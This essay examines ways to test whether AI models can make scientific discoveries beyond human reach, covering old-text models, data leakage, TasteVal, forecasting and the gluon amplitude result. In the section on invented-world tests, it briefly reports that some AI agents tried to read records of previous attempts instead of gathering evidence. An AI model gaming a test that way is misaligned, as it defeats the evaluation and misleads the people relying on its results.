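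A test's question must not give away the answer. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* reports that Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind thinks a language model could probably derive general relativity from Einstein's assumptions, but that coming up with the assumptions is the hard part. Zahavy (2026) argues in *LLMs can't jump* that present AI has no mechanism for coming up with them, because it learns by reducing errors and Newton's theory made hardly any. Such a system would have explained Mercury's orbit with an unseen planet, as astronomers did. But Einstein also knew that Newton's theory contradicted special relativity, and a reasoner can notice a contradiction without new measurements.

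In 1907, Einstein published the idea that gravity and acceleration are equivalent, so a model whose training data ends in 1911 could have read about the step that Zahavy considers hardest. A 1906 cut-off would test his argument better.

The model also has to choose its own best theory. If it proposes 1,024 theories and a physicist who knows the answer picks the right one, the physicist has supplied ten bits of the information needed for the discovery.

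Success would be strong evidence against Zahavy, but it would show only that a machine can match Einstein. People made every discovery in the historical record, so no test of this kind can show that a machine has gone beyond what any person could do. The same limit applies to a variant that Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, suggested in 2025. He would test a model on a discovery too recent for it to know, which avoids the need for old books.

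### How later knowledge leaks in

Telling a modern model to pretend that it is 1911 isn't enough. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) cites research in which models recalled economic figures from their training even when the researchers told them not to use information from after a certain date.

Training a model only on old text is hard. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* gives some of the reasons: a book from 1925 may have a preface from 1960, library catalogues contain wrong dates, and editors add footnotes to old texts. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913. Despite heavy filtering, information about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 leaked into the model. The researchers traced both leaks to journals and other series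 that the catalogue dated by their first volume.

Such leaks are rare. When Luo and colleagues asked about 1,168 events from after the cut-off, the leakiest version of TypewriterLM showed real knowledge of only 0.6% of them. But even a small leak could ruin this test. If one token in a million came from after the cut-off, the training text would contain 54,000 such tokens, enough for a short book on relativity.

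Knowledge can also leak in when developers teach the model to hold a conversation. The makers of talkie, a larger model trained on text from before 1931, used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge its answers. A modern judge may reward answers that fit modern knowledge, including in physics. Luo and colleagues avoided this by allowing only answers built from the words of an old source text, plus a short list of words such as "the" and "this".

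### What models trained on old text can do

The published results fall far short of general relativity. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) showed their model a few examples of Python, a programming language from 1991, and gave it 100 tries at each of a set of programming problems. The model solved only problems that needed a single line or a small change to one of the examples. In one case, it had seen a program that encodes a message by shifting each letter, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus to a minus. That suggests some grasp of what it means to reverse an operation, but it is a very small discovery.

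TypewriterLM scored 27.9% on the harder part of a multiple-choice school science test, where guessing gives about 25%. Talkie scored 35.6%, and a modern model with fewer parameters than either scored 51.6%. Models this weak would fail the 1911 test even if AI had no limits.

Their training data also lacks much of the relevant physics. TypewriterLM's training text is in English, while Einstein published in German, and its one collection of scientific papers makes up 0.13% of the total. Models in other languages exist, such as the Polish ones in *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), but a fair test would need a model trained on physics texts in several languages.

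Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect more than a trillion tokens of old text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Such a model would still be far less capable than the models of late 2026. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems might narrow the gap, because a program can check the answers without using any modern text.

Another way to prevent leaks is to run the test in an invented world. ARIA (2026), a British government research agency, tests AI agents in simulations with hidden rules that they must work out. No book contains these rules, and people could take the same test from the same starting point. However, some agents in early runs tried to read the records of previous attempts instead of gathering evidence.

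### Research with a fixed number of experiments

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) compared people and models on eight real problems from AI research, including choosing training text and making models resist malicious prompts. They keep the tasks secret but describe one they didn't use, in which the researcher picks 500 million tokens of training text in nine languages from a pool of about five billion.

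The person or model being tested only designs experiments and interprets the results. A separate AI agent, the same for everyone, writes and runs the code. Each attempt ends after 40 hours of computing on one graphics chip or 120 hours in total, whichever comes first. Participants see how their solutions do on one set of data, but their final score comes from another set that they never see.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The experts spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the relevant field before they started, and could not use AI to plan or interpret experiments. At least two attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard for that task. The main measure is

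computing the expert needed to reach a score / computing the model needed to reach the same score

so a model that needs 10 hours to match what took the expert 20 gets a 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide because results often differed by orders of magnitude between tasks. An average attempt cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with an expert, including the computing.

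TasteVal bears on the claim more directly than an exam does. An exam contains only questions that somebody can already answer, and its scores can be misleading even on those. The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* reports that researchers at Yale and elsewhere checked 250 physics answers from AI models that had been marked wrong, and found only 12 genuine physics errors. Most of the other problems were in the questions or the marking. In TasteVal, nobody knows the best possible answer, and a model can't do better by writing code faster or running more experiments at once. It has to choose better experiments or learn more from each one.

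But the test does not hold the amount of thinking constant, because it sets no limit on how much a model can write within the 120 hours. When Jaffe and Sherburn made the older Opus 5.0 keep thinking while it waited for results, its efficiency rose by 38%, although the estimate is uncertain enough that the true effect could be zero. So part of Opus 5.5's lead may come from fast thinking. A fairer test of insight would let the experts think for months between experiments.

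The trends also look more like growing efficiency than results beyond human reach. Since December 2025, the efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months. Their final scores, not adjusted for the computing they used, have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of speeding up.

### What TasteVal leaves out

Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model compare 540 of the models' final solutions with the published literature. Some tuned a known method, and others combined several or altered one. None contained a component that was new to the literature, and neither did any of about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful attempts. The experts' solutions were similar, with 20% tuning a known method, 72% combining several and 8% altering one. Opus 5.5 therefore beat the experts without a new idea in this sense, and TasteVal can't show whether a model would have one when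 a problem required it.

The tasks also come with a quick, reliable score. On four of them, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score and left Opus 5.0 to work out how to measure progress. Its efficiency fell by about half, though with only four tasks this could be chance. Models were worse than the best experts at recognising noise. These experts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

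TasteVal gives everyone the problem, so it doesn't test the choice of what to work on. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) comes closer. It asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better, and compared their answers with the preferences of experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, hardly better than guessing, while the researchers agreed with one another about 77% of the time. But a test like this can't detect judgement better than the researchers' own, because a model that correctly preferred a proposal every expert had underrated would be marked wrong.

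### Predicting results before anyone knows them

A forecast of an unpublished result avoids that problem, because it can be checked against the result itself. Someone who understands a subject better should also be surprised by it less often.

Jaffe and Sherburn tested how well models could predict the results of 1,173 experiments from four of their tasks. Each model read the description of an experiment and the results of earlier ones from the same attempt, then predicted the score. Jaffe and Sherburn measured the error relative to how much scores had typically changed from one experiment to the next. Repeating the last score gave an error of 0.61. Even a perfect forecaster would have an error of at least 0.21, because identical experiments give slightly different results. The best models have closed about half of this gap, and on the current trend, models would close 90% of it by late 2030.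 The published results compare models with simple rules, so they don't show how well experts would have done.

In 2024, a team led by Bradley Love of University College London gave neuroscientists and language models pairs of summaries of recent studies, one with the real result and one with an altered result. The models picked the real one 81% of the time and the neuroscientists 63%. The same year, Luke Hewitt and colleagues found that GPT-4 predicted the results of social science experiments, including unpublished ones, at least as well as human forecasters. Both findings are old by AI standards, so current models may well do better.

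Biologists have run a blind test of protein structure prediction, called CASP, since 1994. The organisers collect proteins whose structures laboratories have worked out but not yet released, and teams predict their shapes. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92 out of 100, far ahead of every other team's entry. A score of about 90 is roughly as good as an experiment.

A high score in forecasting drug trials can mean little, because most drugs fail. In 2023 Insilico Medicine reported that its forecasting system had correctly predicted the outcomes of 79% of the Phase 2 trials that had finished since it published its predictions for them. But someone who always predicted failure in Phase 2 would be right about 72% of the time.

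A good forecaster may also just have read more. To separate insight from breadth, researchers would have to give the experts every relevant paper and plenty of time to read, then see whether the model still predicted better. They would also have to check that the model isn't remembering the answer. One way is to remove the evidence from the question, since a model that can still answer evidently isn't reasoning from that evidence. *Reading or Remembering?* describes financial research in which models got only a company's name, its stock ticker and a date. The models often gave an answer for dates before the end of their training, but rarely for later ones.

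### How people and machines improve with more time

If a machine's only advantage is speed, people should catch up with more time. In 2024, Hjalmar Wijk and colleagues at the evaluation group METR measured how human and AI scores on AI research tasks changed with the time allowed. With two hours each, the best AI agents scored four times as high as human experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours in total, spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the agents. So the agents at that time were fast but stopped improving early.

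More recent models keep improving their solutions for longer. In TasteVal, 21% of GPT-5's attempts improved after the first 30 hours of computing, compared with 43% of Fable 5.1's. EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions on 86 of 100 Scientific Coding* (2026) describes a test that gave AI agents up to 12 hours to improve each program. But a comparison with a finished expert solution measures human performance at only one point in time, so it doesn't show whether the experts would have caught up in another month.

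The most interesting result would be human scores that level off below the machine's as people get more time. But slow progress is easy to mistake for a plateau. Suppose a machine scores 80. One person's score approaches 60 and never passes it, while another person gains 15 points every time the hours double and would eventually reach 80.

| Hours of work | Person who levels off at 60 | Person who keeps improving |
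|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 30 |
| 20 | 45 | 45 |
| 40 | 56 | 60 |
| 80 | 60 | 75 |
| 101 | 60 | 80 |

Someone who stopped the study after 40 hours could not tell a person who would match the machine after about 100 hours from one who never would.

Someone who has really plateaued may be tired, or stuck in a rut that a colleague could get them out of. A study could test this by bringing in new people and checking whether they get stuck at the same point. The researchers could then offer hints, starting with very small ones. If people who had been stuck for months finished the problem soon after seeing one sentence of the machine's solution, they could evidently follow the idea but had not found it. The same result across many people and problems would be the best practical evidence for the third reading, in which people could follow the answer but would never find it, although it couldn't prove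 that they never would.

### Zenil's test of compression

In *Nature Communications* in 2026, Hector Zenil of King's College London and his colleagues published a test of superintelligence meant to avoid human standards altogether. In Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), Zenil defines a superintelligence as a system that is flawless at identifying the key features of data and predicting whatever can be predicted. Most AI tests reward behaving like an intelligent person, but he doesn't consider people the best standard.

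Zenil's team gave language models three kinds of task: finding the essential pattern in data, working backwards from data to a process that could have produced it, and continuing or generating short sequences. The tasks are based on compression. A string of 100 binary digits that alternates between 0 and 1 has a short description, "01 fifty times", and anyone who finds it can predict the next digit. Most strings have no such description. Fewer than one in 500 strings of 100 digits can come from a program at least ten digits shorter. Zenil regards the history of science as a series of compressions in which, for example, a few laws replaced long tables of planetary positions.

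Some newer models did worse on the test than their predecessors. Zenil concludes that developers have been training models to do well on human-style tests without making them more deeply intelligent. Yet in the same interview he says that AI systems had just solved 50-year-old mathematical problems very creatively. He credits this partly to the symbolic tools that developers now connect to language models. So a system can evidently make discoveries even if it scores poorly on his test.

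The test has other weaknesses as a measure of insight. No program can find the shortest description of every string, for much the same reason that none can solve the halting problem, so the examiners have to estimate its length. For short sequences, search can replace insight completely. There are only about two million programs of up to 20 binary digits, and a laptop could try them all, stopping any that ran too long. *SuperARC*, a 2025 preprint about the approach, reports that the team's own method, built on the same theory as the test, beat the language models on short binary sequences.

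Flawlessness is also the wrong standard for this question, because it would rule out a machine that made one mistake but solved a thousand problems no person ever could.

### Judging a new claim

None of these tests can settle what happened in a particular discovery. Anyone who wants to judge a new result can still learn a lot by recording five things:

1. How much search the machine did, including failed attempts and the search that went into its training.
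2. What data it used, and whether people had the same data. For example, IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) describes how GPT-6.2 Astra identified the likely author of an unsigned sketchbook from 1808, and found a travel journal of his that a doctoral thesis had cited. That looks like breadth.
3. What guidance people gave, especially who chose the problem and who noticed the promising direction.
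4. Whether people can follow the result, and not merely check that it is correct.
5. Whether people who have followed it can use the idea on a new problem without the machine, as the grandmasters did with AlphaZero's ideas.

A February 2026 result in particle physics is a good case to try this on, because the physicist Andrew Strominger was unsure whether he could have solved the problem without unlimited time. It concerns gluons, the particles that hold the nucleus of an atom together. Physicists use numbers called amplitudes to calculate how likely gluons are to interact in a given way, and they had generally assumed that amplitudes of a certain kind were zero. Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026) describes how Strominger and three other physicists worked with two OpenAI models to show that these amplitudes are not always zero.

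The search was modest, as far as is known. GPT-5.2 Pro proposed a general formula, and a stronger internal model proved it after running for 12 hours. The article doesn't give the number of failed attempts. OpenAI's announcement says that the physicists had already worked out the cases with up to six gluons by hand. Their answers were very complicated, and the model simplified them enough to find a pattern. People also provided a good deal of guidance. Strominger chose a problem that physicists understood well enough to state clearly and had already made a serious attempt to solve.

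The group checked the calculations by hand and wrote the paper within a week, so people could follow the result, which rules out the fourth reading. It is less clear whether people can extend the idea by themselves. According to the announcement, the group had already extended the formula to gravitons, but with GPT-5.2's help.

The model's result seems to be an insight, because finding a simple pattern in complicated formulas is different from calculating more of them. But the result fits the first reading, in which AI gets there sooner, at least as well as the third. Strominger himself said that the physicists might have thought of a clever trick the next day, or might never have got there. The group could have learned more by giving the six-gluon results to other physicists for a few months before publishing the formula.
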